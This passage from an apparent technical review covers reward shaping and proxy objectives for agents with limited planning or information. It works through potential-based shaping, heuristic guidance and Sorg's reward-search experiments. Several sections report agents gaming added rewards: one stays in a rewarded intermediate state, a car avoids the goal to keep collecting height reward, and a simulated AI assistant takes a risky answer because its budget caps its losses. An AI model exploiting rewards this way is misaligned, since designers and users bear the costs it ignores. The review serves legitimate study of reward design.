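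A correction based on the average error can even have the wrong sign. If the estimates averaged 0.4 on the same line, the true advantage would average 0.3, so the agent would overrate the option by 0.1 on average. Correcting that average would mean a penalty of 0.1 for accepting, but the best correction would still be a bonus of 0.2. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which the agent is right on average about both options and still needs a penalty for accepting.

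On a straight line, the best bonus is the intercept divided by the slope. A flatter slope means the agent's estimate contains less information about the true advantage. With an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, the best bonus is 1, which makes the agent accept regardless of its estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels give blinking as an example. People can refuse to blink for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely to have reliable information that refusing is a good idea.

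Unlike Rayo and Robson's correction, the bonus does not generally make the agent choose as a fully informed agent would. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, accepting succeeds with a probability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. Rejecting always succeeds with probability 1/3, but the agent's signal about this is pure noise. The best bonus is 1/3. The success rates calculated from this set-up are 50.0% with no bonus, 52.5% with the best bonus and 55.6% for an agent that knows both probabilities. Telling the agent the correct probability for rejecting would therefore raise the success rate by more than twice as much as the best bonus does.

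A designer might instead change the agent's beliefs. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies a principal who delegates a decision to an agent who must make a mental effort to acquire information. A principal who gives one of two possibilities a probability of 0.7 does best with an agent who initially gives it about 0.6, but an agent whose initial belief is too biased acquires information that doesn't benefit the principal. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, argue that people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones may compensate for distortions in how they value payoffs. Correcting only the probability weighting could then make their choices worse.

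### Value the agent already understands

If the agent correctly estimates the advantage of accepting an option, the best bonus is zero, however valuable the option is. For example, if the agent knows that accepting is worse than rejecting by 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 would make it accept anyway. The bonus should therefore depend only on the value that the agent fails to see. In Samuelson and Swinkels's example, an agent that wants sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire for courtship.

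*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much harm a second reward can do. In its example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the ordinary state and waits for another opportunity. The designer judges the agent by its average reward per step.

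Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the goal gives a reward of 100. A full circuit takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Then suppose the designer replaces the penalty of 1 in the intermediate state with a reward of 5, because the state leads to the goal. With this change, a full circuit earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent stays there, and the designer loses 1 at every step, the worst result possible. Because the agent plans perfectly, it had already accounted for the intermediate state's full value as a route to the goal, and the extra reward gave it a reason to stop there.

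In this example, Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little of an intermediate state's value into its reward has this effect if the final reward is large enough and opportunities are rare enough. They leave a general theorem to future work, but they expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit low-reward states that lead to them.

The mixing can also occur without a deliberate bonus. A common way to learn a reward function is to infer it from people's choices between short sequences of behaviour. But a person may choose a sequence because of what it makes possible later, just as someone who dislikes vegetables may eat them for their health. Marklund and colleagues show that a method that doesn't account for this can assign the later benefits to the intermediate states as rewards. A designer who then adds a correction for the same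 benefits would reward them twice.

An agent may also learn what the designer knows by examining its own objective. Rayo and Robson's formula assumes that the agent forms its beliefs from *t* alone. But in the storage example, an agent that could read the penalty −4(*x* − 10)² in its utility function might infer that the designer's estimate was 10 and count it twice, as if the designer had both told it the estimate and changed its objective. It would then store 10.08, and the expected loss would rise from 0.8 to about 0.93. Samuelson and Swinkels say that, in humans, a strong urge is evidence about what worked for our ancestors, and that a rational person should consider how much weight to give it. But they think it unlikely that people systematically reasoned this way during our evolution, and their model excludes it.

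The agent may also discover some errors without help. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people fear snakes more than mushrooms, when both can kill. In their example, each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the person notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the person ill. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of dying. If they make the same mistake about the mushroom, they have a 0.2% chance of dying the first time and will probably not eat it again. A built-in fear is more useful for the swamp, because the agent is unlikely to discover its mistake there in time.

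### Corrections that depend on the available options

How an agent misjudges an action may depend on the situation. Samuelson and Swinkels compare hunting for a steak with eating one that is already within reach. In one of their examples, rejecting the steak succeeds with probability 1/2, but the agent's signal about this is noise. The agent observes without error the probability that accepting succeeds. This probability is spread evenly between 1/8 and 1 for the hunt and between 3/8 and 3/4 for the steak within reach, so its average is 9/16 in both situations.

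The best bonus for eating steak is 1/8 when the agent has to hunt for it and 3/8 when the steak is within reach. Hunts vary more in how dangerous they are, so a hunt the agent thinks poorly of is more likely to be a bad one, and the designer should leave more of that decision to the agent. A single bonus can't be right in both situations, but a designer who can attach utility to the visible presence of a steak can combine a bonus of 1/8 for eating with a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten. The penalty doesn't affect the hunt, and when the steak is within reach, the two add up to 3/8.

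In these examples, an agent with better information needs a smaller correction, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that this is not always so. They give another example in which the agent needs no correction where its information is worse and a penalty where its information is better. This can happen because the correction depends only on the cases in which the agent is nearly indifferent.

Penalties of this kind can also distort earlier choices. A person who is certain to refuse the steak may still stay away from the restaurant, because refusing is unpleasant. With the numbers above, an agent that refuses a steak in view has an expected utility of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. If it could choose its situation beforehand, it would prefer one with no steak and a success probability of 0.3, even though refusing the steak would succeed with probability 0.5. A penalty meant to improve a different decision would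 therefore lower the probability of success by 0.2. The designer needs to test the best correction for one decision together with any choice that determines whether the agent faces that decision.

### Objectives that misstate later satisfaction

Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, consider a designer who changes the agent's objective between choices. They begin with the finding that people expect to be much happier if they move to California, although Californians are no happier than other people. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which a person gets afterwards. Robson and Samuelson ask why the two would evolve to differ.

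The best utility function depends on two limits. Utility must stay within a fixed range, say from 0 to 1, because the brain signals that produce it have a minimum and a maximum strength. The agent also cannot reliably distinguish options whose expected utilities are very close. It is therefore better to make utility change steeply around the outcomes the agent is likely to be choosing between. If the designer spread the range evenly over every possible outcome, many options would look almost the same and the agent would often choose the wrong one. In the model, the best utility function is a step that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Because luck also affects the outcome, the probability of passing the threshold still rises gradually as the agent's choices improve.

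The agent makes one choice in each of two periods, and the designer cares about the total result. After the first period, the designer can adjust the threshold to reflect the first result. Suppose the best first choice yields 10 on average and the best second choice yields 5, and the first period has no other effect on the second. The first threshold is then 15. If luck raises the first result to 13, the new threshold is 18, so a final total of 16 gives a utility of 0 instead of the 1 it would have given under the first threshold. If the first result is only 7, the threshold falls to 12, and a total of 13 gives a utility of 1 instead of 0. On average, very good results give less utility than the agent expected, and very bad results give more.

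The adjustment helps the agent make its second choice, but only if the agent doesn't foresee the adjustment when making its first. Robson and Samuelson consider a case in which the first choice may change which second choice is best, but not how much that second choice adds on average. The adjusted threshold then gives the agent a one-half chance of a utility of 1, whatever it chose first. An agent that knew this would have no incentive to make a good first choice. They conclude that evolution does better with an agent that mispredicts its later satisfaction.

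The first limit applies to a program if the designer caps its rewards, and the second applies if its estimates of reward are noisy. Shifting the range of allowed rewards to suit each stage could then help the program choose, as it does in the model. But a program that has been through several adjustments has the evidence to predict the next one, and once it does, it may lose the incentive to do well in the earlier stages.

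## Correcting for a short planning horizon

At the fork, a bonus of 2 got the one-step agent into path B. But the number was a guess, and once there was a way back, a four-step agent could collect the bonus over and over. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of added reward that a far-sighted agent cannot exploit in this way. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds

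$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from *s* to *s′*. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. This is potential-based shaping.

Suppose the designer sets each state's potential to the true remaining value, meaning the highest discounted return still available from that state. The potential is then 8.1 at the fork, 9 and 10 at the two points along B, and 0 at the end of either path.

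| Move | Designer's reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to the end of A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 8.1 = −8.1 | −7.1 |
| Fork to the first point on B | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| First point to the second | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Second point to the end of B | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

The one-step agent enters B because that move scores 0 and the alternative scores −7.1. With these potentials, every move on the best path scores 0, and a wrong move lowers the agent's score by exactly the amount the designer loses, here 8.1 − 1 = 7.1. Moving back from the first point on B to the fork scores 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71, so neither the one-step nor the four-step agent does it.

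### Why a far-sighted agent ranks plans as before

Suppose a plan takes the agent through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s_d*, with designer's rewards *R*₀, *R*₁ and so on. Each potential between the first and the last appears twice in the discounted sum, once as a gain for entering the state and once as a charge for leaving it. The two amounts are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t\bigl[R_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^tR_t+\gamma^d\Phi(s_d)-\Phi(s_0).$$

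The last term is the same for every plan that starts at *s*₀, so it cannot affect the choice. If the agent looks all the way ahead, the term with Φ(*s_d*) disappears, either because the discount shrinks it to zero or because the plan ends in a state with a potential of 0. Shaping then lowers every plan's score by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. If the agent looks only *d* moves ahead, the Φ(*s_d*) term remains. In effect, the agent adds up *d* of the designer's rewards plus the designer's estimate of all later rewards.

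Giving an end state the wrong potential can change which choice looks best if the program stops there. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that the original guarantee covers tasks that go on forever or that finish in a state the agent never leaves. Suppose the designer wrongly gives the end of A a potential of 10. Entering it then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent stays there forever, it loses 1 on every later move, and these losses, discounted back to the fork, total 9 and cancel the gain. If the program stops when the agent arrives, the losses never occur. A then scores 10 against 8.1 for B, before subtracting the potential of the fork from both, and even a far-sighted agent makes the wrong choice.

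Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse, that no other form of added reward gives the same guarantee. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes a complete set of possible transitions between states. Other added rewards may be harmless in a particular environment, as the bonus of 2 was in the original fork.

### How much depends on the designer's forecast

B's score of 8.1 comes entirely from the designer's estimate when the agent looks one or two moves ahead, and entirely from the 10 at the end when it looks three moves ahead. An agent with a shorter horizon therefore depends more on the designer's estimate. If something has blocked path B since the designer set the potentials, the one-step agent still enters it.

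When a task is longer than the agent's planning horizon of *d* steps, an error of *e* in the potential of a plan's last state shifts the plan's score by γ*ᵈe*, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shift is 90% of the error for a one-step agent, 35% for a ten-step agent and 12% for a twenty-step agent.

The forecast can be inaccurate as long as it puts the options in the right order. The one-step agent enters B whenever the potential of the first point is above 1.11, although the true value is 9. Designers normally use estimates, because finding the exact remaining value of every state requires solving the whole problem first. These estimates can come from a formula, from records of past behaviour or, for language models, from an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be.

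### Evaluating the last state

Chess programs have long had a similar correction built into the planner, which searches a few moves ahead and adds an estimate of how good the final position is. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) uses the telescoping sum to show that this is equivalent to potential-based shaping. If the designer uses the same numbers as final-state estimates or as potentials, a plan's scores under the two methods differ only by the number for its starting state. The designer can therefore put the correction in the planner or in the reward, whichever is easier to change.

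So if a short horizon is the agent's only limit, using the exact remaining values as potentials restores the best behaviour, and no other reward function can do better. The same potentials work for every horizon. Sorg observes in his dissertation that designers generally derive shaping rewards from the environment and their own objective, without considering the agent. The right bonus for entering B, by contrast, depended on the agent's horizon.

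Planners used in practice have other limits too. Checking every possible result of every action takes too long, so Sparse Sampling, one of the planners in the comparison, draws a few random results for each action and averages them. The averages are noisy, and choosing the highest one makes the options look better than they are. If two options are each worth 0 and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the higher estimate averages 0.5. UCT, a widely used planner that simulates whole sequences of moves, also underestimates good plans because its early simulations include many bad moves.

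These errors arise at every depth of the search, but a potential can change a plan's score only according to where the plan starts and ends, so two routes of equal length between the same two states receive the same correction. A general reward function can treat them differently, for example by penalizing a move next to a pit wherever it occurs in the plan.

Sorg and colleagues compared two kinds of reward in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits. One kind could assign any number to each combination of state, action and next state, while the other had to be potential-based. The designer received 1 each time the agent reached the goal, and falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. The researchers gradually adjusted each kind of reward to raise the designer's return.

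With Sparse Sampling, which drew two results per action, general rewards beat potential-based ones at every planning depth and brought the agent close to the best possible behaviour. When the agent used the exact remaining values, it did better looking one move ahead than three, because those values already corrected its shortsightedness and each extra level of search added sampling errors.

The UCT test used mazes in which actions never failed, so randomness in the maze could not explain the results. General rewards again came close to the best possible behaviour at all tested depths, while potential-based rewards worked less well at a depth of 15 than at a depth of 5. At a depth of 5, potentials adjusted to suit the agent also worked better than the exact remaining values, so the true value of a state is not necessarily the most useful number to give an agent that makes errors when planning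 how to reach it.

This comparison does not measure how well the general rewards would work with other agents. A far-sighted agent might not behave well with them, and the designer would have to search for rewards again for a different planner. The maze also has only 25 squares, which is small enough to list a reward for every possible move.

### When a shorter horizon helps

A short horizon, treated so far as a defect, can be an advantage when the agent has to estimate its model from limited experience. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They shortened the horizon by lowering the agent's planning discount factor, while still judging the agent by the true one. This reduces the weight of distant rewards without removing them. A discount factor γ is often converted into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) moves, so 0.99 gives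 100 moves and 0.9 gives 10.

Their explanation is overfitting, in which a method with many possible answers picks one that fits the noise in its data. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An agent that considers only the next reward has one best policy, whatever it believes about where its actions lead (assuming it knows the rewards and there are no ties). As the planning discount rises, more policies could be best under some set of beliefs. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough discount at least 256 of them could be best, so an agent with little data can easily pick the wrong one.

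Jiang and colleagues tested this in random environments of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. The agent had between 2 and 20 samples of what each action did in each state. Raising the planning discount always improved the policy's performance in the model estimated from those samples. In the real environment, performance rose and then fell, and the best planning discount was higher when the agent had more data.

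They also proved an upper limit on the loss, made up of two parts. The loss from ignoring the future falls as the planning discount factor rises, while the loss from trusting a poor model grows. This is why an intermediate horizon can be best, but designers can't use the limit to work out which one. The limit is also very loose. If the true factor is 0.99, planning at 0.9 makes the first part alone 90 times the maximum reward, when the highest possible return is 100 times that reward. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from a short horizon when the agent has an accurate model.

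A designer with computation to spare should therefore check the agent's model before lengthening its horizon. If the model is poor, it may be better to keep the horizon short and supply the missing value from another source. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this. The designer provides a heuristic *h*, a guess at the remaining value of each state, and chooses a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then learns with a changed reward and a lower discount factor:

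$$\tilde r=r+(1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma.$$

The heuristic adds back the future value that the lower discount removes. If *h* is exact, path B at the fork scores 8.1 for every λ, but λ determines how much of that score comes from the heuristic.

| λ | Discount the agent uses | Part of B's score from the real 10 | Part from the heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
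| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 7.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.56 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 0 |

Path A scores 1 throughout. With λ at 0.3 and no heuristic, the agent would compare 0.73 with 1 and take A.

Potential-based shaping alone may not make learning faster. Cheng and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm with the original discount factor still estimates the distant consequences of every move, even if the potentials already account for them. Lowering the discount factor as well does not always work. With a discount factor of 0, only the first move affects the shaped return from the starting state, so an algorithm that maximises this return is not trained to choose well in any other state. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by letting the agent act for as long as the original task requires, then training it with the lower discount factor on all the states it visited.

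Cheng and colleagues illustrate the choice of heuristic with a row of ten states. There is a small reward just to the left of the start. Going right brings a penalty at first but is the best policy in the long run. With its discount factor halved and no heuristic, the agent behaves shortsightedly. They then test two heuristics at the same discount factor: the value of each state to an agent that moves at random, and its value to the shortsighted agent. From the starting state, the random agent collects even less reward than the shortsighted one, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the true values. The learning agent finds the best policy with the random agent's values but not with the shortsighted agent's.

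A poor heuristic does less damage if its influence is temporary. Cheng and colleagues start with a low λ and raise it as the agent gathers experience, so that the agent ends up learning from the designer's own objective. This only works if the agent can eventually handle the full horizon. Otherwise, the designer has to keep using the heuristic.

### Correcting an agent's estimate of value

An agent that is still learning can also fail to foresee the benefit of knowing more. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) treats added rewards as corrections to the agent's estimates of value, and divides that value into two parts. The value of information is how much more reward the agent can expect because of what it has learned so far. The value of opportunity is the reward it could expect from its current state with only its initial beliefs.

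In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but one time in ten there is something better on a nearby bush. Checking the bush uses energy, but it is worthwhile if the caterpillar gives enough weight to later rewards. If it goes, it either finds the better food and stays there, or finds the bush bare and returns to the weed permanently.

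Common learning algorithms do not account for the value of information, so designers often reward them for visiting new states or trying varied actions. Other added rewards and penalties compensate for errors in the agent's estimate of the value of opportunity. A reward for being close to the goal helps an agent that initially expects too little from nearby states, and a penalty for bending a robot's joints too far helps one that expects too much from risky positions.

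Added rewards lead to bad behavior when they don't match the real value. An agent that earns a reward for observations it cannot predict may sit in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it never learns to predict the next picture. An agent that earns a reward for observations it can predict may stare at a blank wall.

Lidayan and colleagues show that an agent's loss is the discounted sum, over its moves, of the difference between the value of the best action and the value of the action it chose. A mistaken estimate is therefore harmless unless it changes the choice. For the same reason, Samuelson and Swinkels base their bonus on the options between which the agent is nearly indifferent.

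To limit the harm from added rewards, Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything that has happened in training, and not only on the current state. They prove that the optimal behaviour is eventually almost unaffected if this potential

- has an upper limit, and
- never falls during training.

Within an episode (one run of the task), the potentials cancel, leaving only the final one dependent on what the agent did. A number that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually stop rising noticeably. From then on, the policy with the highest shaped return is within any chosen margin of the best possible return for the designer. The theorem does not specify how long this takes or guarantee that the agent will find that policy.

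In one test, 1 of 100 levers gave a reward of 10, and the potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. This number never decreases and is at most 100. The agent tried more levers than it did without the added reward, and still ended up pulling the right one. When the agent instead got the added reward for varying its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others.

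Another test used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car in a valley must build up speed by first driving up the slope opposite the goal. The designer's reward is −1 for each time step until the car reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of encouraging the car to climb.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | The car avoided the goal to go on collecting the reward |
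| The same distance used as a potential | The best policy was unchanged, but learning did not improve |
| The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, used as a potential | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not avoid it |

They suggest that the ordinary potential failed because the car lost reward each time it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed. The greatest distance so far never falls, so the car lost no reward by rolling back.

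Forbes and colleagues found a similar problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds one unless it is encouraged to explore. They tested three existing methods for adding an exploration reward without changing the best policy. One subtracts all the added reward at the end of each episode, and another reduces it to zero over the course of training. None of the three did better than the plain exploration reward, which isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

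Their own method changes the exploration reward only when that reward would make a worse action look better than the best one, or the reverse. This method did better than the plain exploration reward. The exact version requires the best return available after each action. In practice, the method uses the agent's estimates, so poor estimates may lead to wrong corrections.

### When the agent stops before the costs do

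All these corrections assume that the agent takes into account whatever number the designer adds. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do not. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and its process ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore cannot lose more than it has left, much as the owners of a limited company are not liable for all of its debts. The designer may have to bear any loss beyond that.

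In their example, an AI assistant must keep a user satisfied, and the user leaves if total satisfaction falls to zero. A satisfied response adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. One round is left, and total satisfaction is 10.

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward to the designer | Expected reward the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
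| Ask for more detail | Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The designer would choose the moderate answer, but the agent gives the extreme one because it counts both kinds of dissatisfaction as a loss of 10. Increasing the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to a million changes nothing, because the agent still counts a loss of 10 and the extreme answer still scores 9. Giving a very low potential to the state in which the user has left would fail for the same reason. With a budget of 60, the agent would count 60 of the 100 and choose the moderate answer, but increasing the penalty further would again have no effect.

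Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer should reward an outcome that the harmful action cannot produce. A reward above 9 for a neutral response makes the agent ask for more detail. They prove that some adjustment of this kind can always prevent a given outcome if two actions share no possible outcomes. The drawback is that asking for more detail is worth only 1 to the designer, compared with 7 for the moderate answer.

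They describe this as the only way to discourage the extreme answer, but another would work with the numbers in the last round. If the agent earned 1 for a dissatisfied user, the moderate answer would score 9.1 and the agent would choose it. This outcome is better for the designer, although anyone reading the reward function would probably think that rewarding dissatisfaction was a mistake.

The result assumes that the designer can reward outcomes but not actions. If the designer could subtract 2 for an extreme answer, that answer's score would fall to 7.1 and the agent would choose the moderate one. The result also assumes that the reward stands for something that runs out, such as money or a user's patience. A program in an ordinary simulation has no such limit, so it counts the whole penalty.

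A longer horizon can make the agent more careful, because running out of budget would end its future rewards. In the calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But this caution protects only the agent's own future rewards, so it disappears when the budget is low and the last round is near, even if the designer's costs will continue long afterwards.

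## Finding the objective by simulating the agent

Rayo and Robson's correction requires knowing what the agent would believe after every possible observation, and exact potentials require the remaining value of every state. A designer who knows neither can still search for a proxy, provided that the agent is a program and the designer can simulate its environment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the features that the reward may use. A feature is a number the agent can calculate at each step, such as 1 if it has just eaten and 0 otherwise.
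2. Give each feature a weight. The agent's reward is the weighted sum of the features.
3. Run the limited agent with this reward and score the run by the designer's objective.
4. Repeat with other weights and keep the ones with the highest score.
5. Compare the winning reward with the designer's own objective in new runs.

At the fork, suppose the features are the designer's reward and a 1 for entering B. Four of the possible weightings give these results:

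| Weight on designer's reward | Weight on entering B | Designer's return with a one-step agent | Designer's return with a three-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 8.1 | 1 |

The last weighting makes the agent avoid the designer's reward. The one-step agent avoids the reward of 1 on path A, so it takes path B and receives a reward of 10 that it didn't foresee. A search that simulates only this agent scores the weighting as highly as a sensible bonus. A high score therefore shows only that the proxy reward works for the simulated agent in the simulated environment.

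Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which action scores highest, so Sorg and colleagues searched only sets of weights whose squares add up to 1. The number of combinations still grows quickly with the number of features. Trying five values for each weight means testing 125 combinations for three features and nearly 10 million for ten.

### What a search can gain

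Sorg and colleagues compare six types of agent, which differ in their objective and in settings such as planning depth or learning rate.

| | Settings the designer usually uses | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings without any limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer's own objective** | A | B | C |
| **Best available objective** | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table never lowers the designer's expected return, because each move adds agents to choose from without removing any. Sorg and colleagues argue that E will often do better than B, so a proxy can recover some of the return the designer loses when they cannot use C.

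They also conjecture that an agent without limits needs no proxy. They name E and F as the equal pair, but their reason, that an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's objective, applies to C and F. In his dissertation, Sorg states the result for the two unlimited agents and no longer calls it a conjecture. The result follows almost from the definition, since "without limits" means that the designer can choose any rule for turning past observations into actions, and C therefore already follows the best rule.

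Finding the best settings within the agent's limits is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. They show that a proxy can improve a particular agent, but they don't rule out that better settings would have improved it as much.

### Foraging with a limited planner

In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. Walls turn the rows into dead-end corridors, and one worm is always at the far end of one of them. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's objective is the average number of worms eaten per step.

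The bird sees the worm and learns an accurate model of the grid, but it plans only a fixed number of moves ahead. It needs to plan eight moves ahead to foresee a meal from every position. If the worm is beyond its horizon, every action scores zero and the bird moves at random.

The proxy combines a reward for eating with a reward for actions the bird has not taken recently. The second feature is 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action taken one step ago and 0.95 for one taken 20 steps ago. A positive weight on this feature makes the bird search the corridors systematically until the worm comes within its horizon, so the designer doesn't have to estimate the value of any square.

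Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, scoring each candidate over 10,000 steps. They tested the best candidate and the designer's objective over 200,000 steps, averaging the results over 200 trials. The proxy made no difference at depth 0, because a bird that plans no moves ignores every reward, or at depths 8 and 9, because the bird could already foresee every meal. It helped most at the depths in between, where the bird sometimes did as well with the proxy as it did when planning two moves further with the designer's objective.

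The other foraging experiments gave the bird an unlimited planning horizon but a faulty model. In one, it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had searched. In Dark Room, it couldn't tell two neighbouring squares apart. In Windy, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, but it planned as if the worm's location didn't affect its movements. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step.

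| Task | Random actions | Designer's objective | Proxy | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

When the food was hidden, the bird with the designer's objective ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model predicted more food where it had already found some, so it tended to keep searching the same place. The best proxy had a weight of 0.989 on actions not taken recently and only 0.147 on eating. Sorg explains that the larger weight had to encourage exploration and also overcome the model's false predictions of food nearby. With this proxy, the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps. The comparison agent, which kept track of where it had looked since its last meal, ate one about every 9 steps.

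The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The agent did more than 8,000 times as well with the proxy as with the designer's objective, but only about 12 times as well as it did by moving randomly. A designer should include random behaviour in the comparison, because an agent that plans with a bad model can do worse than one that doesn't plan.

In Dark Room, the bird with the designer's objective kept entering the dark squares and leaving on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other side. In Windy, it tried to push past the fan, although walking around was quicker. The proxy for these tasks penalized going where the model had recently made wrong predictions, and slightly rewarded actions the bird had rarely tried. Without that reward, a bird that starts with a poor model of everything might never improve it. The comparison agents in both tasks were the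 best ones that avoided the difficult squares. In Dark Room, an agent that remembered its position could probably do better by walking through the dark squares.

Only the experiment with different planning depths tests how far ahead an agent looks. The hidden-food agent's foresight is limited because it lacks facts it would need to predict its next meal. Dark Room and Windy test wrong assumptions in the agent's model. A fifth experiment tests learning in an agent that swings a two-part arm until the tip reaches a given height. Instead of planning, this agent estimates the value of its actions by dividing the possible positions and speeds into coarse blocks. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every block size except the largest.

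### Swapping the rewards

Sorg and colleagues also tried each task's best reward in the other task. The Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in Windy, compared with 0.0806 for Windy's own. The Windy reward scored 0.0896 in Dark Room, about the same as Dark Room's own. A rounded version of the two rewards did well in both tasks.

This is only weak evidence that the rewards are robust. The two searches had found nearly the same weights:

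| Reward found in | Eating | Model errors | Rarely tried actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 |
| Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 |

The swap therefore changed the reward very little. The agent was also the same, and both grids offered a way around the squares where its model was wrong. If the only route to the food led through one of those squares, the same penalty could keep the agent from reaching it. Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary. Protecting a design against a wrong forecast includes testing it in environments that differ more from the simulated one.

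The tasks share the same type of limit, which suggests that a designer should choose features by asking what the agent gets wrong. Sorg's dissertation derives one such feature mathematically. It considers an agent that knows how likely each of several environments is, but saves computation by planning as if it were in their average. Rewarding this agent for visiting places where the possible environments differ, as measured by their variance, makes it explore efficiently, with a proven upper bound on how much experience it needs.

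### Counting the cost of the search

The foraging results don't include the computation used to find the rewards. The designer might have done better to use that computation for deeper planning. Bratman and colleagues use the term "strong mitigation" for cases in which searching for a reward is the better use of limited computation, even after counting the computation the search requires.

One program built to test this approach has two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic chooses a reward function, the actor plans with it, and the critic scores the results by the designer's objective. One version of the critic treats each reward function like a slot machine with unknown winnings, trying different ones but favouring those that have scored well. It has to keep a reward function in place for some time before evaluating it, because the actor's earlier choices still affect the score.

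In a small foraging grid, the designer did better with a shallow planner and a critic when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, a deeper planner using the designer's objective did better, and it acted optimally at a depth of 11 moves. The proxy was therefore worth using only when there was too little time to plan deeply enough.

The same method worked on the board game Othello. At the largest setting tested, the critic nearly doubled the time per move, but agents with a critic still played better than agents without one when both took the same time per move. Learning these rewards took 30,000 games against a fixed opponent. The tests used the same opponent, so they don't show how well the rewards would work against others.

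No single reward function helped much in a task where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. The critic did better when it learned to choose a reward to suit the situation, in effect setting the actor one subgoal after another. But this critic did badly when the actor was still learning its model. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the actor's changing behaviour may have misled the critic.

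### Improving the reward step by step

Trying weightings separately wastes information, because a run can also show which way to change the weights. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg and colleagues adjust the weights while the agent runs. Their method requires small changes in the reward to cause small changes in behaviour. The agent therefore chooses each action *a* with probability

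$$\mu(a)=\frac{e^{\tau Q(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\tau Q(b)}},$$

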